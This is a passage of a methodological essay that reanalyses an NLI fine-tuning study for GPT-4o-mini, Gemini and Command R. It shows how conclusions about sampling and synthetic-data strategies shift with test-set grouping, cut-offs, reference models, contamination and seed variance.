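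With the published groups, GPT-4o-mini loses more on challenge sets than on standard ones. Grouping by its own few-shot scores reverses the order, and so does using either version of Gemini as the reference. This happens because GPT-4o-mini's two largest losses are similar in size, and the published groups place one (SciTail) in the standard group and the other (ANLI round 1) in the challenge group. Moving ANLI round 1 puts both losses in the standard group.

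Gemini's results are steadier. It loses far more on the challenge group in every row except the last, where its own few-shot scores define the groups. Most of its loss comes from COPA-NLI and INLI-I, which are hard for the other models but easy for Gemini before fine-tuning. So whether Gemini loses more on hard data depends on whether the data is hard for Gemini or for models in general.

The study's broader finding does not rely on grouping the sets, so it does not depend on a cut-off. Averaged over all eleven sets, fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 4.35 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.96 for Gemini. These averages do depend on which sets the researchers included, and the few-shot prompts had the advantage of worked reasoning.

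Stacey and colleagues checked their conclusions about the training strategies under two other groupings, but did not include the few-shot scores in that check. The fine-tuned baseline is a more natural reference for comparing strategies, since each strategy starts from it and tries to improve it. Grouping by a score measured after the treatment is a problem when comparing few-shot prompting with fine-tuning.

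### Regression to the mean

Grouping by the few-shot scores also introduces a bias, but in the opposite direction, because of regression to the mean. Every measured score includes some luck, so a set that scores unusually low in one measurement tends to score higher in the next.

Suppose fine-tuning has no effect on some test set, and the model's true accuracy is 71% both before and after. Each measurement is off by 3 points, upwards or downwards with equal probability, so it comes out at 68% or 74%. With a cut-off of 70%, the set's apparent change depends on which score decides the group:

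- If the score after fine-tuning decides, the set enters the challenge group only when that score is 68%. The score before averages 71%, so fine-tuning appears to cost 3 points.
- If the score before fine-tuning decides, the set enters the challenge group only when that score is 68%. The score after averages 71%, so fine-tuning appears to gain 3 points.
- If an unrelated model's score decides, the luck in the two measurements has no influence on the group, and the average change is zero.

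The standard group has the opposite error in the first two cases. These errors are in the same direction as in the recalculated results for GPT-4o-mini, where the few-shot grouping makes fine-tuning look less harmful on challenge sets and more harmful on standard ones.

But the effect of luck is probably too small to explain that difference. Stacey and colleagues also ran the baseline with 20 seeds instead of five. If bad luck had put sets into the challenge group, the extra runs should have raised that group's average, but it fell slightly, from 59.62% to 59.57%. The standard average rose slightly, from 79.63% to 79.80%, and all eleven sets stayed in their groups.

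The few-shot scores for GPT-4o-mini come from a single run, so it is harder to tell how much they depend on chance. ANLI round 1 scored 77% in that run, seven points above the cut-off. With 1,000 test items, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the set would probably stay above the cut-off in a repeat run. The few-shot grouping for Gemini is less certain because four sets (ANLI rounds 2 and 3, SciTail and FEVER-NLI) score within three points of the cut-off.

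A compromise is to group the test sets by the average of their scores before and after fine-tuning. If luck affects both scores about equally, the two biases cancel. For GPT-4o-mini, ANLI round 1 averages 71.49%, so the groups are the same as with the few-shot scores. For Gemini, the challenge group becomes ANLI rounds 2 and 3 and WANLI, and the losses are 5.28 points on challenge sets and 4.84 on standard ones. With this grouping, neither model shows a clear extra loss on the sets where its own accuracy is low.

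### What makes a reference model independent

A better remedy is to group the test sets by the accuracy of a model outside the comparison. Its random errors are then unrelated to the errors in the scores under study, which removes regression to the mean.

Command R meets that condition for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and it supports the published groups. But it was also fine-tuned on SNLI. If training on SNLI's photo captions tends to harm accuracy on certain kinds of text, Command R will score low on those sets too, and grouping by its scores will still tend to put them in the challenge group. To measure how much fine-tuning harms accuracy, the reference should therefore be a different model that has not been fine-tuned on SNLI. Few-shot Command R would be a good choice, but the study does not report its scores.

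The published tables allow a version of this test in which each model's few-shot scores define the groups for the other. When Gemini's scores define the groups, GPT-4o-mini loses 3.61 points on challenge sets and 4.51 on standard ones after fine-tuning. When GPT-4o-mini's scores define them, Gemini loses 11.73 points on challenge sets and gains 0.69 on standard ones. The claim that fine-tuning does more harm on challenging data therefore holds for Gemini but not for GPT-4o-mini, though the challenge group for GPT-4o-mini contains only two sets.

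Using several reference models would reduce the influence of any one model's peculiarities, but the grouping would still depend on which models researchers chose. A panel of three encoders and Command R would put ANLI round 1 in the challenge group, while a panel of mostly recent models with few-shot prompts might not. It helps to choose the models before seeing the results and to report the test sets on which they disagree.

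The reference includes the prompt as well as the model. Madaan and colleagues tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with the Llama models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models did poorly on four of five NLI benchmarks when the prompt contained no solved examples. A single example raised accuracy substantially, and using more than three or four added little. A researcher who prompts the reference model without examples will therefore call more test sets hard than one who includes a few.

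### How the label expires

Groups defined by a reference model's accuracy can become outdated as models improve. Gupta and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best result among their fine-tuned models with high in-distribution accuracy was 66.0% on ANLI round 1, 53.5% on round 2 and 49.6% on round 3. Gemini-2.0-Flash, with three examples in its prompt, scored 79.70%, 71.50% and 67.08%. By the 70% rule, all three rounds were hard for the best of the earlier models, but only the third is hard for Gemini.

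Challenge sets tend to stop being difficult for many models at once. Gupta and colleagues found that models of various types and sizes all did well on Breaking NLI, so using a slightly weaker reference model would not have kept that set in the challenge group for long.

ANLI round 3 has lasted longer. In Madaan and colleagues' tests from 2024, the best models reached 80–90% on some benchmarks but did not exceed 70% on round 3, even at 405 billion parameters. Newer open models give similar results. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, compared a few long examples with many short ones in prompts of limited length. They tested six models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families on round 3 and reported macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and then averages the three labels. These are the scores for the larger model in each family:

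| Model | No examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.09 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.84 |

The three smaller models scored between 45.5 and 47.0 without examples, and none exceeded 54 with them. These scores are macro-F1, so the 70% rule, which is based on accuracy, does not apply to them directly. The right-hand column shows the best result from several prompt designs, which slightly overstates the models' performance.

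These are small and medium-sized open models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest commercial models of 2026 would do on ANLI or WANLI. Developers rarely publish such results. Madaan and colleagues found that, among the papers announcing major language models, only GPT-3's included an NLI score. Some newer commercial models have been tested on related data. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports tests of 56 models, without examples, on MedNLI, a medical NLI dataset. GPT-4o-mini's highest score was 83.91 and GPT-5's was 86.31. The improvement is modest, but GPT-4o-mini already did fairly well on this dataset.

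Researchers still use ANLI as a difficult test. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) uses SNLI as the favourable case and ANLI as the adversarial one. The accuracy gap attributed to its graph representation was 1.9 points on SNLI and 14 points on ANLI.

Disputed labels can also keep a test set in the challenge group. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. As models improve, ambiguous items may account for a growing share of the remaining errors. This may be one reason accuracy on WANLI stays below 70% with every reference model in the study.

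To keep results comparable over time, researchers can record the exact version of the reference model, its prompt and the date, and keep the groups fixed when they add newer models. The fixed groups show progress on the same tests. Researchers can also report how the groups would change with a newer reference model, which shows where current models still fail.

### Test data seen before fine-tuning

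A reference model may also score well on a test set because the set was in its pre-training data. Outsiders cannot check this for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini or Command R. A set could then be classed as "standard" partly because it is old and widely copied.

Madaan and colleagues could check for contamination because they trained two Llama-style models themselves, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. They looked for runs of eight consecutive tokens that appeared in both a test item and the training data. They counted an item as contaminated if the share of its tokens in such runs was above a threshold. They then compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the clean items. If memorised items had raised accuracy, it would be higher on the full set.

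They found virtually no such inflation on SNLI, MNLI, HANS, ANLI or αNLI (in which a model chooses the hypothesis that best explains two observations). HANS had almost no overlap with the training data. Large parts of SNLI, MNLI and αNLI overlapped with it at low thresholds, probably because their premises come from public texts. Reading a premise in its original source does not reveal the hypothesis or the label, which may be why the overlap made no difference.

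ANLI was harder to check because nearly every item shared at least one eight-token run with the training data. The apparent benefit of contamination rose sharply at the strictest threshold, but Madaan and colleagues think this is because so few clean items remained for comparison.

This is good evidence that overlap with web text did not inflate the scores of those two models, but it is weaker evidence about the commercial ones. The check covers only pre-training, and developers may also add NLI datasets during instruction tuning, the later stage that trains a model to follow requests. Gupta and colleagues note that the instruction data for Flan-T5 contained training data for most of the tasks they tested it on. Training examples from ANLI could help a reference model on the ANLI test sets even if its training data contained none of the test items. Madaan and colleagues' check also left out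 WANLI, SciTail, FEVER-NLI, COPA-NLI and INLI.

Using a dataset newer than the model partly guards against the model having trained on the test examples. INLI appeared in 2025, after the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini that the study used, so that model cannot have trained on the finished dataset. But it may have trained on the older datasets that INLI was built from.

### Test sets built against one model

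When people build a test set by looking for one model's mistakes, that model is a poor judge of the set's difficulty. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how large this effect can be. They took the SNLI and MNLI evaluation sets, along with two question-answering sets, and removed the examples that a chosen "adversary" model found easy. The procedure works roughly as follows:

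1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data and use it to turn each example into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of these lists.
3. Remove the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly.
4. Repeat until a round removes few examples.

Phang and colleagues did this filtering with 18 adversary models and tested fine-tuned versions of the same models on the remaining examples. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder sets for every model. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model.

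The filtered sets were less useful for comparing models. On SNLI and MNLI, the models' scores ranged from about 35% to 45%, so a few items could change the models' order, and the rankings varied with the adversary. A model usually dropped several places in the ranking when it was its own adversary, and it never rose. The stronger adversaries also left more items on which human annotators disagreed.

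They found signs of the same unfairness in ANLI, where people wrote the examples. Most models trained on SNLI and MNLI scored at about chance on rounds 2 and 3. RoBERTa-large, which the writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored clearly below chance.

RoBERTa-large was also below chance on both rounds in Stacey and colleagues' study. A comparison with DeBERTa-base, which is almost equally accurate on SNLI, supports the same explanation, although two models are too few to prove it. RoBERTa-large scores 2.56 points higher than DeBERTa-base on ANLI round 1, but 4.72 and 3.54 points lower on rounds 2 and 3.

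Adversarial sets can still be useful. Phang and colleagues found that both filtering and adversarial writing made the data harder for models in general, and that stronger models still tended to do better on ANLI. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 also do poorly on round 3, although none of them was used to build ANLI.

Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to measure a set's difficulty with the model that helped build it. In Stacey and colleagues' study, using RoBERTa-large as the reference would not have changed ANLI's group, because the other encoders also score far below 70% on all three rounds. That choice would matter more if the sets were ranked by difficulty or selected for the largest drops in accuracy.

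A model can also have an unfair advantage on a test set that it or a related model helped write. Gemini-Pro produced the hypotheses in INLI, and few-shot Gemini-2.0-Flash scores 85.10% on INLI-I, compared with 60.80% for few-shot GPT-4o-mini. Gemini-2.0-Flash may be better at recognising what a text implies, as its high score on COPA-NLI suggests. But it may also benefit from similarities between its phrasing and assumptions and those of Gemini-Pro, so it is a doubtful reference for deciding whether INLI-I is hard.

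## Recalculating the results under different groupings

The comparison between training strategies also depends on how the test sets are grouped. The regrouped figures below are recalculated from Stacey and colleagues' published tables and are for GPT-4o-mini unless another model is named. Gains over the baseline are calculated from unrounded averages, so a few differ by 0.01 from the published gains.

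### The check in the study

Stacey and colleagues checked their grouping in two ways. First, they moved FEVER-NLI, the standard set closest to the cut-off, into the challenge group. Then they put it back and moved INLI-I into the standard group. The table shows the averages under all three groupings, with the regrouped columns recalculated from the accuracies on each test set.

| Strategy | Challenge, published | Standard, published | Challenge with FEVER-NLI | Standard without FEVER-NLI | Challenge without INLI-I | Standard with INLI-I |
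|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.62 | 79.63 | 61.27 | 81.73 | 59.26 | 76.59 |
| Misclassified Sampling | 59.39 | 78.62 | 61.17 | 80.31 | 59.89 | 75.00 |
| Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling | 60.77 | 78.93 | 62.20 | 80.96 | 60.52 | 76.11 |
| Difficulty Score Sampling | 60.46 | 79.92 | 62.06 | 82.00 | 60.65 | 76.52 |
| Uncertainty Sampling | 61.07 | 80.28 | 62.57 | 82.47 | 61.16 | 77.01 |
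| MNLI Domains Generation | 58.90 | 83.20 | 60.91 | 85.75 | 59.47 | 78.67 |
| Short & Simple Generation | 58.81 | 83.29 | 60.91 | 85.74 | 60.17 | 78.08 |
| Long & Simple Generation | 58.43 | 82.46 | 60.52 | 84.82 | 60.11 | 77.05 |
| Long & Complex Generation | 60.87 | 82.24 | 62.58 | 84.59 | 60.76 | 78.77 |

Stacey and colleagues conclude that their findings are consistent across the three groupings, and this is true of the main findings. Under all three groupings, all four generation strategies beat the baseline on the standard group, and Uncertainty Sampling beats it on the challenge group by between 1.30 and 1.91 points. Long & Complex Generation beats the baseline on both groups under every grouping.

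They also write that the sampling methods do better than the baseline on the challenge group in each case. That is true of three of the four methods, but Misclassified Sampling is slightly below the baseline in the published grouping and when FEVER-NLI is moved, and above it only when INLI-I is moved.

Moving FEVER-NLI has little effect because no strategy changes accuracy on it by more than 2.27 points. The only change in the challenge ranking is that Long & Complex Generation moves ahead of Uncertainty Sampling, by 0.01 points. Moving INLI-I has a much larger effect.

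### Moving INLI-I

These are the changes that Short & Simple Generation makes to the baseline's accuracy on the six challenge sets:

- ANLI round 1: +2.90
- ANLI round 2: +0.04
- ANLI round 3: −1.95
- COPA-NLI: +0.08
- INLI-I: −9.40
- WANLI: +3.49

The score changes on the six challenge sets add up to −4.84 points, which gives the published average loss of 0.81. Without INLI-I, the changes on the remaining five add up to +4.56, an average gain of 0.91. Removing one set therefore changes the strategy's average effect on the challenge group from harmful to helpful.

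Without INLI-I in the challenge group, the baseline falls from fifth to last of the nine rows, so every strategy in the study improves the challenge average, including the three that use simple synthetic data. INLI-I was the baseline's strongest set relative to the other rows. Only Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling scores higher on it, and Long & Complex Generation ties.

The standard ranking also changes. Long & Complex Generation rises from fourth to first because it matches the baseline's 61.42% on INLI-I, while Short & Simple Generation drops to 52.02%. Short & Simple Generation leads by a total of 5.24 points over the five original standard sets but trails by 9.40 points on INLI-I, so Long & Complex Generation's average over all six sets is higher by (9.40 − 5.24) / 6 = 0.69 points.

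When the test sets are regrouped, sampling still helps on the challenge group and generation still helps on the standard group, but there is no longer evidence that simple synthetic data harms performance on the challenge group.

There are arguments for putting INLI-I in either group. Accuracy on it is below 70%, and recognising what a text implies is a reasonable example of a harder inference. But all its items are labelled "entailment" and follow a looser rule than SNLI's, so a fall in accuracy may only mean that the model has become stricter. A researcher could also treat INLI as one dataset, which the baseline labels with 75.5% accuracy, and put all of it in the standard group. The challenge results would then match the "without INLI-I" column, but Long & Complex Generation would come third on the standard group, with 81.02%, behind MNLI Domains Generation at 81.70% and Short & Simple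 Generation at 81.65%. Its first place depends on giving INLI-I as much weight as INLI-NLI, which has three times as many items.

#### Other results that depend on INLI-I

Three of the study's secondary findings also change when INLI-I leaves the challenge group.

The filter that discards a synthetic example unless eight labels agree raised the challenge average for Long & Complex Generation by 2.26 points. Most of that gain came from INLI-I, where accuracy rose from 50.34% to 61.42%. On the other five sets, the filter raised the average by only 0.50 points, from 60.26% to 60.76%. Even without the filter, the average on those five sets was 1.01 points above the baseline.

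The share of training data that Uncertainty Sampling replaces also matters less. With the published groups, replacing 10% per label turned the challenge gain into a small loss. Without INLI-I, the strategy produces gains at all three shares, of 1.91 points at 5%, 0.85 at 10% and 1.43 at 15%. The smallest replacement is still the best, which fits the study's interpretation that larger ones over-represent difficult examples.

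For models trained on MNLI, Long & Complex Generation raised the challenge average by 1.56 points. About two-thirds of the total gain came from INLI-I, where accuracy rose by 6.16 points. Without INLI-I, the average gain falls to 0.63 points. The average gain from Uncertainty Sampling falls less, from 1.42 to 1.22 points.

#### The other two models

The study's check covers only GPT-4o-mini. The next table applies the same regrouping to all three models and shows the change from each model's baseline.

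| Model and strategy | Challenge, published | Challenge without INLI-I | Standard, published | Standard with INLI-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Short & Simple | −0.81 | +0.91 | +3.66 | +1.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Long & Complex | +1.25 | +1.50 | +2.61 | +2.18 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, Short & Simple | −1.50 | −1.85 | +2.25 | +1.92 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, Long & Complex | +2.82 | +1.98 | +2.15 | +2.96 |
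| Command R, Short & Simple | −3.03 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.52 |
| Command R, Long & Complex | −1.24 | −0.77 | +1.26 | +0.45 |

For Gemini and Command R, Short & Simple Generation lowers the challenge average whether or not INLI-I is included. These results support the view that simple synthetic data does not help with challenging sets, and the reversal for GPT-4o-mini looks less general than it does when considered alone.

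For Command R, synthetic data no longer always helps on the standard group when that group includes INLI-I, because Short & Simple Generation then lowers the group's average.

### A higher or lower cut-off

Changing the accuracy cut-off moves test sets between groups in order of their baseline scores. The baseline scores higher on ANLI round 1 than on INLI-I, so any cut-off that moved INLI-I would also move ANLI round 1. Each row below gives the gain on the challenge group first and the standard group second.

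| Cut-off | Sets that move | Uncertainty Sampling | Short & Simple | Long & Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | ANLI round 1 to standard | +1.45 / +0.79 | −1.55 / +3.54 | +0.83 / +2.74 |
| 70% (published) | None | +1.45 / +0.66 | −0.81 / +3.66 | +1.25 / +2.61 |
| 72% | FEVER-NLI to challenge | +1.30 / +0.73 | −0.37 / +4.01 | +1.31 / +2.86 |
| 75% | FEVER-NLI and SciTail to challenge | +1.00 / +1.34 | +0.82 / +2.31 | +1.67 / +2.42 |

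The study's FEVER-NLI check is the same as a cut-off of 72%. Another three points moves SciTail, and Short & Simple Generation again changes from a loss to a gain on the challenge group. Its total change over the six original sets is −4.84 points. FEVER-NLI adds 2.27 and SciTail adds 9.12:

(−4.84 + 2.27 + 9.12) / 8 = +0.82

Short & Simple Generation would gain (−4.84 + 9.12) / 7 = 0.61 points on the challenge group if only SciTail were moved. A researcher who corrects for chance, using the most common label as the baseline, might move SciTail and leave FEVER-NLI where it is.

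Moving SciTail and FEVER-NLI from the standard group to the challenge group reverses the published pattern at 75%, so that Uncertainty Sampling gains more on the standard group than on the challenge group. Uncertainty Sampling lowers accuracy on SciTail by 1.08 points and barely changes it on FEVER-NLI, so the move raises the standard gain and reduces the challenge gain. The sets left in the standard group, INLI-NLI and the two MNLI sets, all improve by at least a point.

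Lowering the cut-off to 65% makes the published contrast sharper. Short & Simple Generation then loses nearly twice as much on the challenge group, while Uncertainty Sampling gains as much as before. Stacey and colleagues therefore did not pick the cut-off that most favours their conclusion. But the widest gap in the baseline's scores is between INLI-NLI and SciTail, so 75% is at least as natural a cut-off as 70%.

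The best strategy on challenging data also changes. Uncertainty Sampling has the highest challenge average at 65% and 70%, but Long & Complex Generation has the highest at 72% and 75%. At 75%, it leads by 0.67 points, and Short & Simple Generation comes third, ahead of the other three sampling strategies.

### Counting related test sets once

ANLI contributes three of the six scores in an unweighted average of the challenge group, because each of its rounds counts as a test set. To give ANLI the same weight as COPA-NLI, INLI-I and WANLI, a researcher can average its three rounds first and then average the result with the other three scores.

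Long & Complex Generation raises accuracy by 3.36, 2.18 and 2.04 points on the three rounds, an average of 2.53. It changes the other sets by −0.30, 0.00 and +0.24:

(2.53 − 0.30 + 0.00 + 0.24) / 4 = +0.62

Counting ANLI once cuts this strategy's published gain of 1.25 in half. Almost all of the strategy's benefit on the challenge group comes from ANLI.

Uncertainty Sampling changes the rounds by +1.44, +0.50 and −0.26, an average of 0.56, and the other sets by +7.48, −0.82 and +0.37:

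(0.56 + 7.48 − 0.82 + 0.37) / 4 = +1.90

The gain rises from 1.45 because COPA-NLI, the set with the 7.48-point improvement, now has a quarter of the weight instead of a sixth. The ranking becomes Uncertainty Sampling (61.41%), Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling (61.20%), Difficulty Score Sampling (60.20%) and Long & Complex Generation (60.13%). Sampling looks clearly better than generation, and even Misclassified Sampling beats the baseline by 0.20 points.

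Whether the ANLI rounds should count separately depends on what a researcher wants the average to represent. The rounds share a collection method and most of their premises come from Wikipedia, so a strategy that helps with one will often help with the others. But the writers targeted different models across rounds, and round 3 includes new genres. Short & Simple Generation raises the round 1 score by 2.90 points and lowers the round 3 score by 1.95, a difference that a single ANLI score would not show.

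#### One vote for each dataset

The same reasoning applies to the two MNLI sets, and to INLI-I and INLI-NLI, which share their premises. If each dataset is counted once, the challenge group contains ANLI, COPA-NLI and WANLI, and the standard group contains MNLI, FEVER-NLI, SciTail and INLI. Applying the 70% rule to the merged scores gives this division.

| Strategy | Challenge gain, three datasets | Standard gain, four datasets | Gain over all seven |
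|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty Sampling | +2.80 | +0.38 | +1.42 |
| Short & Simple Generation | +1.30 | +3.41 | +2.51 |
| Long & Complex Generation | +0.82 | +2.71 | +1.90 |

Uncertainty Sampling is still best on the challenge group and synthetic data is still best on the standard group, so this grouping supports the broad conclusion. It does not support the claim that synthetic examples need to be complex to help with challenging data, because Short & Simple Generation now does better than Long & Complex Generation on the challenge group. But three datasets are very few for that comparison, and the difference comes from WANLI, where the gain is 3.49 points with the simple data and 0.24 with the complex data.

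Even without the groups, the best strategy for general use depends on whether parts of a dataset count separately. Across the eleven sets as published, Long & Complex Generation gains an average of 1.87 points, compared with 1.22 for Short & Simple Generation and 1.09 for Uncertainty Sampling. When parts of the same dataset are combined, leaving seven datasets, Short & Simple Generation has the highest average gain.

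### Dividing the challenge group by construction

The GenBench types of shift divide the challenge group into two parts. ANLI and WANLI have harder examples, while COPA-NLI and INLI-I have a labelling rule that differs from SNLI's. The table shows the gains on each part and on the five standard sets.

| Strategy | Standard sets | Harder examples (ANLI, WANLI) | Different rule (COPA-NLI, INLI-I) |
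|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified Sampling | −1.01 | −0.89 | +1.10 |
| Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling | −0.70 | −0.09 | +3.63 |
| Difficulty Score Sampling | +0.29 | +1.08 | +0.38 |
| Uncertainty Sampling | +0.66 | +0.51 | +3.33 |
| MNLI Domains Generation | +3.57 | +0.62 | −3.39 |
| Short & Simple Generation | +3.66 | +1.12 | −4.66 |
| Long & Simple Generation | +2.83 | +1.32 | −6.20 |
| Long & Complex Generation | +2.61 | +1.96 | −0.15 |

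All four generation strategies improve results on the sets with harder examples by more than Uncertainty Sampling does. Simple synthetic data lowers results only on the two sets with a different rule. Those two sets also account for most of the challenge gain from Uncertainty Sampling and more than all of the gain from Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling.

Difficulty Score Sampling fits the original claim best. It gains 1.08 points on the harder examples, compared with 0.29 on the standard sets and 0.38 on the sets with a different rule. This is the pattern to expect if harder training examples teach the model to handle harder inferences.

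Stacey and colleagues attribute the losses on the challenge sets to synthetic examples being too simple. In this grouping, only the simple examples seem to move the model away from the looser meaning of entailment. This is still a difference between simple and complex data, so their advice to generate more complex examples stands, though probably for this different reason.

The last column averages only two test sets, and their scores vary considerably between seeds. These groups were chosen after the results were known, so the explanation they suggest still needs to be tested.

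### Easy, ambiguous and hard items within MNLI

Stacey and colleagues also tested seven strategies on the difficulty splits that Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues made in *How Hard is this Test Set?* (2024). These are the changes from the baseline on each part of matched MNLI:

| Strategy | Hard | Ambiguous | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified Sampling | +1.22 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling | −0.97 | +0.66 | −0.50 |
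| Difficulty Score Sampling | +2.03 | +0.35 | +0.60 |
| Uncertainty Sampling | +1.74 | +1.41 | +1.10 |
| Short & Simple Generation | +5.15 | −3.35 | +1.19 |
| Long & Simple Generation | +4.38 | −1.36 | +1.19 |
| Long & Complex Generation | +0.79 | −0.17 | +1.00 |

The results for the sampling strategies fit the study's account fairly well. As Stacey and colleagues point out, each strategy gains most on either the hard or the ambiguous items. They report that Uncertainty Sampling gains most on the ambiguous items, but according to the accuracies in their table, its gain is slightly larger on the hard items.

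The results for synthetic data suggest that simple examples can help with hard cases. Short & Simple Generation gains 5.15 points on hard items and loses 3.35 on ambiguous ones, and Long & Simple Generation shows the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that hard items are often those on which SNLI's shortcuts fail. Synthetic examples do not come from SNLI's annotators, so they could weaken these shortcuts even if they are simple. Ambiguous items are closer to the boundary between labels, so a small change in the model's threshold for entailment could make it misclassify many of them. The published accuracies are not enough to confirm either part of this explanation.

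#### How many items are in each part

The size of each part can be estimated from the overall accuracies. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the three parts, so if h, a and e are the shares of hard, ambiguous and easy items:

- Baseline: 59.27h + 80.90a + 91.89e = 86.93
- Short & Simple Generation: 64.42h + 77.55a + 93.08e = 87.88
- h + a + e = 1

Solving these gives about 10% hard, 14% ambiguous and 75% easy. The same shares reproduce the overall accuracy of the other six strategies to within about 0.01 points, so the estimate is probably close.

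With these shares, easy items add 0.90 points to Short & Simple Generation's overall accuracy on matched MNLI, hard items add 0.53, and ambiguous items subtract 0.48. The last two nearly cancel, so nearly all of the 0.95-point gain comes from easy items, which is closer to what Stacey and colleagues would expect.

The best strategy for difficult items depends on whether the ambiguous ones count as difficult. On the hard items alone, Short & Simple Generation beats Uncertainty Sampling by 3.41 points. On the hard and ambiguous items together, Uncertainty Sampling gains about 1.5 points and Short & Simple Generation about 0.2.

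On SNLI's own hard items, no strategy changes accuracy by more than 0.43 points, and Uncertainty Sampling adds only 0.22. If harder training examples taught the model to make harder inferences in general, accuracy should improve on these items too. Doubtful labels may limit that improvement, but the gains on hard items appear only when the text also comes from a new source.

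## Separating a group effect from random variation and single test sets

Stacey and colleagues average each fine-tuned model's scores over several training runs, and another set of runs would give a different average. Before attributing a gain to a group of test sets, a researcher has to check that the gain is larger than this variation and does not come from a single set. The gains on single sets, standard errors and intervals below are calculated from the study's published tables.

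### Why scores vary more outside the training data

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on matched MNLI, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on the HANS examples that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

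The contrast arises from the training data, because several different rules label MNLI about equally well and any of them satisfies the training process. These rules give the same labels on text like MNLI but different labels on sentences that MNLI rarely contains, so small accidents of training determine how a model handles those sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises later work by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the 100 models fall into two separate regions of the space of possible weights. Models in one region use syntax on the lexical overlap examples, while those in the other mostly match words.

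The way people build a test set also matters. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of a model's accuracy over N examples into two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [sum of each example's variance + sum of the covariances between examples]

Accuracy varies more between runs when a model tends to get many examples right or wrong together. Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples, and each run has a 50% chance of getting any one of them right. If the examples vary independently, accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. If the set consists of ten templates with 100 examples each, and a run gets all or none of a template's examples right, the standard deviation is 15.8 points.

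Zhou and colleagues ran BERT ten times and measured a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.24 points on matched MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on a template-built test of numerical reasoning. Almost all of the variation on the last two came from examples whose predictions changed together from run to run. Accuracy was much more stable on SNLI-hard, whose examples come from the ordinary SNLI data, so difficulty alone does not make accuracy unstable.

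The problem also occurs in recent image classifiers. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten classifiers. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was 0.057 points, but it was up to 28.9 points for the share of images on which the researchers could prove that small changes to the image would not alter the answer.

### Seed variation in the eleven test sets

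The next table gives the standard deviations, in percentage points, that Stacey and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini over five seeds, and the gains from Uncertainty Sampling over five and 20 seeds.

| Test set | SD, baseline | SD, Uncertainty Sampling | Gain, 5 seeds | Gain, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.33 | +0.15 |
| ANLI round 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | +1.44 | +0.80 |
| ANLI round 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | +0.50 | −0.03 |
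| ANLI round 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.26 | +0.49 |
| COPA-NLI | 2.3 | 5.5 | +7.48 | +4.44 |
| INLI-I | 4.3 | 4.2 | −0.82 | −0.13 |
| WANLI | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.37 | +0.02 |
| MNLI matched | 0.5 | 0.6 | +1.21 | +0.66 |
| MNLI mismatched | 0.7 | 0.4 | +1.00 | +0.46 |
| FEVER-NLI | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.36 | +0.13 |
| SciTail | 3.4 | 2.7 | −1.08 | −1.17 |
| INLI-NLI | 1.2 | 0.9 | +1.80 | +0.45 |

The baseline's score varies about 40 times as much between runs on INLI-I as on SNLI. INLI-I contains only entailments, so a run that predicts entailment slightly less readily loses points across the whole set. Zhou and colleagues describe this kind of effect, in which results on many items change together. On INLI-NLI, where the same shift would lose points on some items and gain them on others, the standard deviation is only 1.2.

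On COPA-NLI, by contrast, the standard deviation more than doubles with Uncertainty Sampling and reaches 7.7 points with Misclassified Sampling and 7.5 with Concatenative Hypothesis Sampling. These are the three strategies that raise the average COPA-NLI score by more than six points. One possible reason is that some runs learn to compare the two causes or effects while others stay near 50%, much like the two kinds of BERT model. The scores of individual runs would show whether they split this way, but the averages and standard deviations don't.

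Seed variation can also affect the grouping. SciTail's five-seed average is less than one standard deviation above the 70% line, so if scores are normally distributed, roughly one run in four or five would fall below that line. An average over more runs varies less. Its standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs) falls from 1.5 points with five seeds to about 0.8 with 20. SciTail's 20-seed average is 73.32%, so seed variation alone is unlikely to move it to the challenge group.

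### The run with 20 seeds

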